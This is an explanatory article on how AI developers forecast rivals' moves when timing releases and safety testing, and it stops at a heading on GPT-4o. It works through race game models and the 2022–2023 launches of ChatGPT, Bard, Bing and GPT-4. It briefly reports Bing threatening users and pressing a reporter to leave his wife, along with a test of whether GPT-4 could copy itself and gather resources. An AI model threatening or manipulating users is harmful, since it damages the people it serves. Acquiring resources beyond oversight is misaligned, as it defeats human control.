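# How AI developers anticipate rival responses when timing releases and safety commitments

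## What it means to anticipate a rival, and how such forecasts can be checked

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. DeepSeek is one of their best-known Chinese competitors. All these companies make similar products, so each has reason to guess what the others will do next.

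Those guesses bear on when a developer launches a model, how long it tests the finished model first, and what it promises in public. Longer testing gives staff and outside assessors more time to look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons, and to build safeguards. Many of the promises appear in a safety policy, which companies also call a framework. It is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each calls for. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards.

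The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, points out that a company risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a model for more testing. The report also finds little evidence so far on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

A developer's commitment can be unilateral or conditional on what rivals do. "We will test every model for three months" is unilateral because it holds whatever anyone else does. "We will test for three months unless a competitor releases something similar first" is conditional, and the words after "unless" are a rival clause. Anthropic's early promise to pause if its safeguards fell short was unilateral, while the offers of September 2026 to slow down depended on others slowing down too. Whether such a condition is prudent or a loophole depends on what the developer would gain by moving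 alone, which a small game can illustrate.

### Two labs and three months of testing

Suppose two labs have each finished a model. Each must choose between releasing now and testing for three more months, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything a lab cares about, such as revenue, reputation and the chance of an accident.

| One lab's payoff | Rival tests | Rival releases |
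|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 8 | 2 |
| Lab releases | 10 or 7 | 5 |

Whether a lab needs a forecast depends on the payoff for releasing alone, the cell with two numbers. Suppose first that this payoff is 10. If the rival tests, the lab gets 10 by releasing and 8 by testing. If the rival releases, the lab gets 5 by releasing and 2 by testing. Releasing is better in both cases, so the lab doesn't need to predict what its rival will do. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs release and get 5 each, though both would prefer the 8 they would get if both tested.

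Now let releasing alone pay 7, perhaps because an untested model is likely to embarrass its maker. Against a rival that tests, testing wins by 8 to 7. Against a rival that releases, releasing still wins by 5 to 2. The lab has to guess. Let p be the probability, in its judgement, that the rival will test. On average, testing brings

8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p,

and releasing brings

7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p.

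Testing has the higher expected payoff when 2 + 6p exceeds 5 + 2p, which happens when p, the chance that the rival tests, is above 75%. A lab that puts p at 60% thinks its rival will probably test, but it should still release, because the expected payoff is 6.2 from releasing and 5.6 from testing.

Game theorists call this version the stag hunt, or assurance game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a test for what a player with no information should do. The player treats the rival's two options as equally likely and adds up the payoffs in each row. Here releasing totals 12 and testing totals 10, so a lab with no information should release.

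*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, describes safety as a collective action problem. A footnote loosens the textbook definition, so that each company would rather cut corners "given what we expect others will do" instead of "regardless of what others do". This change turns the prisoner's dilemma into something nearer the assurance game. The paper also lists five conditions that help companies cooperate. One is high trust, which corresponds to a high p in the table. The other four are a bigger shared gain (the 8), a smaller loss for the lab left testing alone (the 2), a smaller gain from releasing alone (the 7) and a worse result when both release (the 5). These four lower the 75% threshold. It would drop to 50% if the value of testing alone were 4 instead of 2, or to 60% if the value of releasing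 alone were 6 instead of 7.

A pledge by the rival to test can raise p. If it lifts the lab's estimate from 60% to 90%, testing brings 7.4 and releasing 6.8, so the lab tests. But the lab needs some way to check the pledge, because a rival that secretly plans to release would make the same one, since it gets 7 if the lab tests and only 5 if the lab releases. In the dilemma, even a pledge the lab believes doesn't change its choice, because at 90% releasing brings 9.5 and testing 7.4. Changing the payoffs can help there. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies do not race to the bottom, cutting safety work one after another for fear of falling behind, because regulation and liability make failures expensive. In the table, a penalty of 3 on every untested release would make testing at least as good as releasing, whatever the rival chose.

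Going first also has different results in the two games. In the assurance game, if a lab visibly starts testing, its rival gets 8 for testing and 7 for releasing, so the rival tests too. This is the best case for the race to the top, the theory that one developer's good safety practice pushes its rivals to copy it. In the dilemma, the rival gets 8 for testing and 10 for releasing, so it releases. A conditional commitment can lead both labs to test even in the dilemma, because if one lab is bound to copy its rival, the rival gets 8 for testing and 5 for releasing. The commitment must be binding, though, because the lab that made it would get 10 by releasing while its rival tests.

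Real companies can adjust their pace by degrees, and the modelling evidence for that case is discouraging for a company that slows down alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three labs in the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the labs race and would last 69 under a common rule. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. Gan took several inputs from a worked scenario and assumed others, so the months are illustrative and the useful part is the direction of the result.

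Nobody can observe real developers' payoffs directly, so it is uncertain which game they face. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue that the answer depends on the risk of disaster relative to profit. When the risk is low, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, and when it is high, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. They quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that seems to fit the high-risk case. Asked whether he would advocate a pause (a stop to training or releasing more capable models) if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Neither had to act on his answer, because no such pause was on offer, so the answers are weak evidence about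 what either company would do.

### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information about rivals can do harm rather than help. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, nine years before ChatGPT was released.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone gets 0. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. Skimping on precautions can help a team a lot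 when µ is low but little when µ is high, because capability then decides nearly everything.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone, for three states of knowledge. Putting two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 2 into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

- Nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own: 0.
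- Each team knows only its own capability: 1/3.
- Everyone knows everything: 5/12, or about 42%.

The danger comes from close races. Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.2. At full enmity it would do so, because losing brings it nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. This can happen as easily between two highly skilled teams as between two poor ones. If each team instead knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

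The ranking of information levels by risk can change with the settings. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78% when teams know only about themselves and 67% when they know everything, so openness helps in that case. Adding competitors can remove the benefit of ignorance. At the original settings, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk when nobody knows anything from 0 to 60%.

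The model assumes one finish line and one prize. Teams choose once and simultaneously, so they can't respond to a rival's choice or make promises, and only the winner's precautions count toward safety. Askell and colleagues doubt that there is a finish line, because AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) object to the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. They let luck affect the result and found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small advantages decide the race. When luck matters more, the larger effect comes from teams that discover they are far apart and stop racing so hard.

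The lack of promises matters most for AI companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. If a firm can keep a new model secret for some time before deploying it, it can build up an advantage before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, the firms can then sustain pacing (slowing the growth of AI abilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up) only if the delay before deployment is short enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar result for countries, whose agreements hold only while each side still has time to respond to a secret advance.

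These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when teams learn how able their rivals are. In the later models, firms or countries also need to know what their rivals are doing. For example, a lab has a reason to hurry if it learns that its competitor is a week behind, but a reason to wait if it can confirm that the competitor is still testing.

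Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that publishes proof of a dangerous ability so that others can defend against it. The proof also suggests that the lab has made progress, and a rival may speed up in response. In the model, the most advanced labs lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold such proof more often.

### Checking a forecast afterwards

The models assume that the payoffs and beliefs are known. With real companies an outsider has to work backwards from what happened, and for any launch or promise that supposedly answered a rival there are four things to find out:

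1. What did someone predict about the rival, who was it, and did they do so before the rival moved?
2. What did the rival actually do?
3. Would the rival have done it anyway?
4. What changed in testing, safeguards or release?

A company's forecast of a rival's move can be checked only if it was stated before the move. An executive who says in June that the company had expected a competitor's launch in May has not made a forecast that anyone can check. Forecasts made in advance can also be wrong, with large consequences. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Albert Einstein's remark that, had he known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

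It is easy to skip checking whether a change in release date affected safety testing. A company may move a launch forward by a week because its engineers finished early, and still run every test. It may also keep its date and quietly halve the testing. An outsider can therefore learn little about safety from a changed date until someone finds out how long the testers had and what they dropped.

The hardest question to settle is usually whether the rival would have acted anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity work, possibly in response. But that programme had been running since February, and Ding concludes that whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule cannot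 be determined from public records. Ding compares this with a case where OpenAI gave the reason itself. The company reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Self-fulfilling forecasts, which come true because the developer acted on them, make this problem worse. If each lab in the assurance game thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will test, both release. Had each been sure the other would test, both would have tested and each would have received a payoff of 8. Yet each can now cite the other's release as proof that caution would have been naive. In the dilemma, the same pessimism would be harmless because both labs would release whatever they believed.

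Askell and colleagues warned that their own method of treating companies as profit-driven "can be self-fulfilling". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most mental work. It rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to build it, partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

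Some experimental evidence supports the reaction this requires. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants, who chose each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that moved them 50% farther. People chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than players who were ahead. These patterns come from a later analysis of the data; the two preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and participants' taste for it, were not supported. The players were also reacting to moves they had seen, whereas a lab often acts on a move it only expects.

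An outsider needs to know what the rival was planning before the developer acted to tell a self-fulfilling forecast from a correct one. A booked launch event or a dated internal schedule could show this, but such evidence rarely becomes public, so how far a claim can be trusted depends largely on the kind of source behind it.

Policy text is the strongest evidence because it is public and dated, and anyone can compare an old version with a new one. It establishes what a company promised and on what condition, though not whether staff complied. The next strongest is an on-the-record statement by a named person, who can be held to it later. Such people are also talking to customers, regulators and competitors, so a statement made before the event is much stronger evidence than an explanation after it.

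A leaked memo is slightly weaker evidence, because somebody chose what to leak and outsiders often see only part of it. It can be better evidence of motive than a public statement, since the writer was addressing colleagues and did not yet know how things would turn out. An unnamed insider quoted by a reporter is a weaker source than a memo. Readers cannot judge what the person was in a position to see or whether they left on bad terms, and a second outlet's report adds evidence only if it found its own source.

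Dates alone are the weakest evidence. Two launches on the same day could result from a leak, a deliberate attempt to upstage a rival, a shared industry conference or chance, and we can't tell which without one of the stronger kinds of evidence.

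## ChatGPT and GPT-4: launches planned with rivals in mind, 2022–2023

In autumn 2022, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had a chatbot that could hold a long, fluent conversation, but none had opened it to everyone. OpenAI was the first to do so, releasing ChatGPT on 30 November. By the end of March 2023, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also offered chatbots to the public, in some cases only through a waiting list.

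### Anthropic keeps Claude to itself

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president for research, and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and started Anthropic early the next year. By the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 people and a finished chatbot, Claude. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME magazine, Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make the company rich and famous. But he feared that it would also set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept Claude inside the company for further safety testing.

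Amodei gave much the same explanation on a podcast in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he said the company had worried about starting an arms race that would leave it too little time, and that he called the decision "very commercially expensive". According to NDTV, he also reasoned that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks.

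Anthropic first publicly explained its decision to hold back Claude in a March 2023 essay on its views about AI safety. The company dated the first Claude to the spring of 2022, a little earlier than Perrigo does, and wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it. It explained that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So from the start, Anthropic's willingness to hold back a model depended on whether it was ahead of its rivals' models. This is an early case of reasoning from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other models.

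All these explanations came after ChatGPT had shown that a chatbot could start a race. If Anthropic wrote down its prediction in 2022, it has not published the document. That the model existed is much better documented. In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper on training a "helpful and harmless assistant", with details of how hired workers had chatted with it. Anyone at OpenAI could read that paper, but they could not have learned from it whether or when Anthropic planned to sell the assistant.

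Anthropic may have had reasons to wait other than fear of a race. It had 50 people and no consumer business to build on, so it would have struggled to run a chatbot for millions of users. Amodei doesn't mention these limits in any of his accounts, but they would have made the decision easier.

### OpenAI hurries out ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported in February 2023 that the company had planned to launch it early that year. But in mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a chatbot based on the older GPT-3.5 model within two weeks. According to Roose's unnamed sources, some executives worried that rival companies would upstage OpenAI with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and they thought feedback on the older model would help them improve the new one.

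Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel identified one of those rivals in The Atlantic in November 2023, reporting a rumour inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (June 2026) gave the most specific account. In the text Daily Sabah carried, four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had learned of Anthropic's project and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately ordered a competing product fast-tracked. ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

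The three accounts are consistent, but all rely on unnamed sources, and the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a less dramatic account on the record, telling Forbes in early 2023 that nobody at the company had been especially taken with the chatbot. According to Forbes, OpenAI shelved it in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November when those tools failed to catch on with its own staff. Both versions could be true, since OpenAI could have revived the chatbot for its own reasons and still chosen the date because of a rumour.

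OpenAI had good reason to be so worried about a start-up with a few dozen employees, because they were former colleagues who had helped to build OpenAI's own models. The quarrel has lasted. In a Financial Times commentary, *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the deep split between the two companies for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models.

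OpenAI's reported fear that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot looks wrong. Amodei had decided against a release, and Anthropic did not open Claude to customers until March 2023. By then, Anthropic has said, ChatGPT had helped remove its reason for waiting. If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI's forecast was close to self-fulfilling. OpenAI hurried because it expected a rival chatbot, and this made it easier for Anthropic to justify releasing one. But Anthropic might have released Claude in early 2023 anyway.

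The rumour probably brought OpenAI's first popular chatbot forward by a few months at most, because the company already had GPT-4 nearly ready and a chatbot it had built but not released.

The effect on safety work was mixed. Hao and Warzel reported that some employees were uneasy about the rush. Preparations for GPT-4 had already stretched the staff, and the company was still building its software for monitoring users' behavior. OpenAI also did not publish a system card (a report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards) for ChatGPT. On the other hand, paying customers had been using GPT-3.5 models for months, so the underlying technology was not new to the public. Releasing the older model also let OpenAI release a chatbot before its rivals while GPT-4 stayed in testing.

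OpenAI's larger mistake was underestimating public interest in ChatGPT, which it presented as a "low-key research preview". According to Hao and Warzel, employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. Executives were trying to get ahead of one small rival and apparently did not foresee that the launch would alarm the largest companies in the industry.

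The board did not get a chance to raise that possibility. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, former director Helen Toner testified that the board had learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had said the same on a podcast in 2024, but not under oath. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

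Their testimony establishes that management acted without consulting the board, but it is much weaker evidence of why. Altman might have been in a hurry, or he might have thought a research preview too minor to mention. The verdict does not clarify his motive either. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) recorded that the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

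### Google and Microsoft join in

Google had been able to build a chatbot for years. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers involved, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a public release and that executives had refused, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left to start their own chatbot company. In August 2022, Google began letting people sign up to try LaMDA, but only in a few narrow demonstrations.

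Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that wrong answers carried far more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up, so the company had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported. People go to a search engine for facts, and a chatbot that makes things up could damage a business that brought in well over $100 billion a year. Google lost little by waiting while nobody else offered a popular chatbot, but once ChatGPT had millions of users, waiting began to look risky too.

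On 21 December 2022, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". A memo and an audio recording they had obtained showed that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto the response to ChatGPT. In March 2023, Pichai told the newspaper's technology podcast that he had not issued a code red himself, though he said others at Google might have used the phrase in emails.

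A month later the same newspaper described an internal slide presentation at Google. The company planned a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical, and it intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release. Because the leaked slides directly concerned the review process, they are good evidence that a rival's launch affected safety work.

Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, partly out of fear of Google. In a June 2019 email that became public through a US antitrust case, its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that Google's lead in AI had made him "very, very worried". By early 2023 Microsoft had OpenAI's newest model and a search engine, Bing, with a tiny share of the market. It told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue.

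Google already had a good idea of Microsoft's plans. The Information had reported in early January that Microsoft would add ChatGPT's technology to Bing by the end of March, and Google had scheduled its own event on search and AI for 8 February. On Monday 6 February, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, in a blog post. Microsoft unveiled the new Bing the next day. It is unclear whether Google chose Monday to get ahead of Microsoft, but it announced Bard before the product was ready. Only selected testers could use it, and the public in the United States and Britain could not join a waiting list until 21 March.

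The hurry showed almost at once in Google's advertisement for Bard, which included a sample answer crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day. A spokesperson said the mistake highlighted "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that Google was starting its programme of outside testers that week. Google had therefore announced the product before outside testing was properly under way.

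Bing's mistakes took longer to surface. About a week after the launch, the engineer Dmitri Brereton checked Microsoft's demonstration and found that Bing had made up figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. Early users then found that long conversations could go badly wrong. Bing's replies included threats against some people and, in a two-hour exchange with Roose, declarations of love and appeals to leave his wife. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, a restriction it could easily have imposed before the launch.

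On the day of the Bing launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that Google was the 800-pound gorilla of search and that he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he added. Most developers in this period feared a rival's reaction, but Nadella wanted one for commercial reasons. Answering a query with a chatbot costs more than returning a list of links, and he told the Financial Times that profit margins in search would fall permanently. Google earned most of its money from search and Microsoft very little, so a costly contest would hurt Google more.

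His remark is also a rare public forecast of a rival's behaviour, but it was easy to get right because Google had announced Bard the day before. Google did continue to respond. In April 2023 Grant and Karen Weise reported in The New York Times that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's release in March because they thought its statements were inaccurate and dangerous. Their director, Jen Gennai, changed the document they had written. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. Google released Bard anyway and called it an experiment.

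The same article quoted an internal email that Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote while the company was preparing its own products. He argued that it would be a fatal error to "worry about things that can be fixed later", because the first company to introduce a product tends to win in the long term. The email is strong evidence of his own motive, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft dropped any particular test.

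Google had already begun to give the public access to LaMDA gradually, so it would probably have released a chatbot eventually even without ChatGPT. The evidence that ChatGPT influenced Google is that the company moved faster and shortened its reviews to do so.

### OpenAI asks forecasters about a race

OpenAI spent the same winter finishing GPT-4, which it released with a system card on 14 March 2023, when Anthropic and Google also had launches. A short passage in the card, headed "Acceleration", is the most direct evidence from this period that a developer formally forecast how its rivals would respond to a release.

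In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about racing, which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It called these dangers acceleration risk. For background, a footnote cites *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model in which teams sacrifice safety when a race is close. Another quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore knew the theory and considered it relevant to its own launch.

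To better understand the risk, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them to predict how concrete signs of acceleration would change if OpenAI altered some feature of the release. The card's examples are the timing, the communications strategy and how the company made money from the model.

The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3, the model that had brought the company wide attention in 2020.

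OpenAI had learned from recent releases, however, that a quiet announcement may do little when a model offers something new that ordinary people can easily use. The card does not name ChatGPT here, but the description fits it well.

In a separate study of GPT-4's effect on international stability, OpenAI concluded that the model would most likely have an effect by raising demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed conditions that could speed up a race, including government innovation policy and knowledge passed between scientists. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental.

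### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI did not wait the further six months, and the launch was not especially quiet. Brockman demonstrated GPT-4 in a public livestream, subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT got access that day, and the company publicized early customers such as the language-learning company Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley.

OpenAI was less open about how GPT-4 worked. Its technical report omitted the model's size, the computing power used in training and how the company had assembled its data. *OpenAI*, an assessment of the company's transparency by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company's stated reason, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Keeping such details secret could slow down imitators and so reduce acceleration. But a company that cared only about profits would do the same,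 so the secrecy is poor evidence that OpenAI took the forecasters' advice.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI cited acceleration risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Another version of the card says eight months. Neither figure matches the seven months between the end of training in August 2022 and the launch in March 2023. Some of the work began before training ended, on unfinished versions of the model.

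In that time, more than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for dangers in areas such as chemistry and cybersecurity. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not. By OpenAI's measurements, the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content.

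Not all of this time was a delay for safety. A freshly trained language model is awkward to use, and much of the training that makes it safer also makes it a better product, so OpenAI would have needed some of those months anyway. The last stage was also rather quick. OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release, although it had already tested several similar versions.

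On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it. People had therefore been talking to a version of the model since 7 February, while OpenAI was still preparing its own release. Anyone who asked the forecasters about the effect of delaying GPT-4 needed to specify whether Bing would be delayed too. If only OpenAI had waited, one of the more provocative launches of the year would still have gone ahead.

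The card does not settle this, and it leaves out nearly everything else one would need to judge the forecasts:

- how many forecasters took part, and when they made their predictions
- the exact questions, and the signs of acceleration they had to predict
- any probabilities, or the size of the expected effect
- the other changes that they thought would help
- how OpenAI weighed the advice against the cost of following it

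The most important omission is the size of the predicted effects. "Reduce acceleration" could mean that rivals would reach GPT-4's level a week later or a year later. A six-month delay would not be worthwhile if it slowed rivals by only a week, but it might be well worth it if it slowed them by a year. The timing of the forecasts also matters, because a forecaster who had seen Google's reaction to ChatGPT would have known far more about how rivals behave than one who answered in September 2022.

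Even with the numbers, nobody could fully score the forecasts. Each one predicted what would happen if OpenAI took a particular course, and only those for the course it took can be checked. The prediction about a further six-month delay cannot be tested because the delay never happened. OpenAI could still have published the forecasts for the launch it chose. If they had proved accurate, outsiders would have had some reason to trust the others.

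GPT-4's technical report credits Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with the acceleration forecasting in its list of contributors. The outside forecasters remain anonymous. Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024, a split that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls dramatic, and later founded a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Any of the four could presumably supply some of the missing details.

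Judging by later events, OpenAI could probably have delayed GPT-4 by another six months and kept its lead. That would have moved the launch to September 2023, and no competitor had clearly matched GPT-4 by then. Google released its strongest Gemini model, a rough equal, in February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3 in March. Perrigo describes Claude 3 as, by some measures, the most capable system available to the public at the time.

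Those dates may understate how long OpenAI could have waited, because GPT-4 put pressure on rivals. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, and Pichai wrote that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Google might have moved more slowly without GPT-4 on the market, but it was already responding to ChatGPT and Bing, and there is no way to tell how much GPT-4 added to its haste.

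In hindsight, OpenAI could probably have delayed GPT-4 by half a year without being overtaken, but it did not know that in March 2023. The delay would have cost it half a year of revenue from its best model, and a weaker chatbot could have won customers. Still, forecasters had apparently told the company that waiting would make a race less intense.

### What Anthropic gained by waiting

Anthropic had tried the kind of delay that OpenAI's forecasters later considered. One can estimate its effect by comparing what happened with two alternatives.

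| What Anthropic does | Likely start of the public race |
|---|---|
| Releases Claude in August 2022 | August 2022, or somewhat later |
| Builds Claude and keeps it back (what happened) | 30 November 2022, with ChatGPT |
| Never builds Claude | Early 2023, with GPT-4 |

Holding Claude back rather than releasing it delayed the race by at most about three months, or about six if the model was ready in spring. The delay may have been shorter because Anthropic would have needed time to turn Claude into a product, and a chatbot from a little-known company might not have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did. But building Claude at all may have brought the race forward by a few months, because the rumour of Anthropic's chatbot reportedly hurried OpenAI. This second estimate is less certain because it depends on unnamed sources, and Roose's sources mentioned more than one rival company, so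 a different rumour could have had the same effect.

Anthropic used the time to develop constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of written principles, and published it in December 2022. It might have finished the work on a similar schedule if Claude had been on the market, but a release would have given a company of 50 people many other things to do.

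The delay in releasing Claude may have been more valuable at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, just when Anthropic could have released Claude. OpenAI reportedly rushed out a product because of a rumour, so it would surely have felt more pressure from a chatbot that people were already using, and the obvious response would have been to release GPT-4. Amodei's decision may therefore have protected the early testing of a rival's model. This is conjecture, but it is the best argument that his restraint allowed more time for safety work outside Anthropic.

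It is harder to judge whether starting the race later made it safer. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT also alerted governments. By July 2023, Amodei was testifying about AI risks in the US Senate. If the race had begun in August 2022, politicians might have paid attention earlier too.

The delay could not persuade anyone else to wait. Perrigo reports that Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma. If that comparison was accurate, OpenAI would have released ChatGPT even if it had known Anthropic's plans. In an assurance game, knowing them could have changed OpenAI's mind. But Anthropic had announced neither the chatbot nor the decision to hold it back. OpenAI reportedly heard that a competitor existed, but Anthropic had made no public promise to wait.

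A promise might not have been enough, because OpenAI would have had to believe it and the relationship was poor. One person who spoke with Amodei around the time he left OpenAI told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. Google was also a competitor. Still, secret restraint could not set an example, since others would not know about it.

The decision hurt Anthropic commercially, although nobody can say how much. Perrigo estimates that it probably cost the company billions of dollars, and according to NDTV's summary of the 2026 podcast, Anthropic lost its lead in the market as a result. This loss is the main reason to think that Amodei's stated motive was sincere, because an ordinary business would have tried hard to avoid it. But many people who worked on AI safety also took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put caution ahead of money, and that reputation helped the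 small company stand out.

Anthropic, which had earlier held back for fear of starting a race, did not show the same restraint in the next round. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a document in which the company sought billions of dollars from investors to build a far more capable model. In it, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

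That forecast now looks doubtful, partly because of Anthropic, which gave up its head start in 2022 and still became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, a profile for the Indian magazine Open, puts the company's worth at $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in late 2026. Losing the head start hurt Anthropic but did not ruin it, which weakens Schillace's argument that the first company to launch tends to win.

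Amodei has never claimed to be certain that keeping Claude from the public was the right decision. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo in 2024. "But it's not totally clear-cut." The founders sounded firmer by the time of the listing, when, according to Singh, they told investors they would make the same decision again.

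## GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.2: launch dates and testing time under pressure from rivals

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had no published rules about which test results should stop a launch. It adopted some that December in a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. Staff would rate each new model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons such as engineered viruses, persuasion, and the ability to act without human help. The online summary of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) restates the rule that the company could release a model only if it rated medium or below with its safeguards in place. From then on, choosing a launch date with a rival in mind could leave less time for a known set of tests.

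Reporters have described three OpenAI launches whose dates rivals may have influenced: GPT-4o in May 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The evidence that testing suffered is good for GPT-4o, fair for o3 and weak for GPT-5.2.

### GPT-4o: one week of tests

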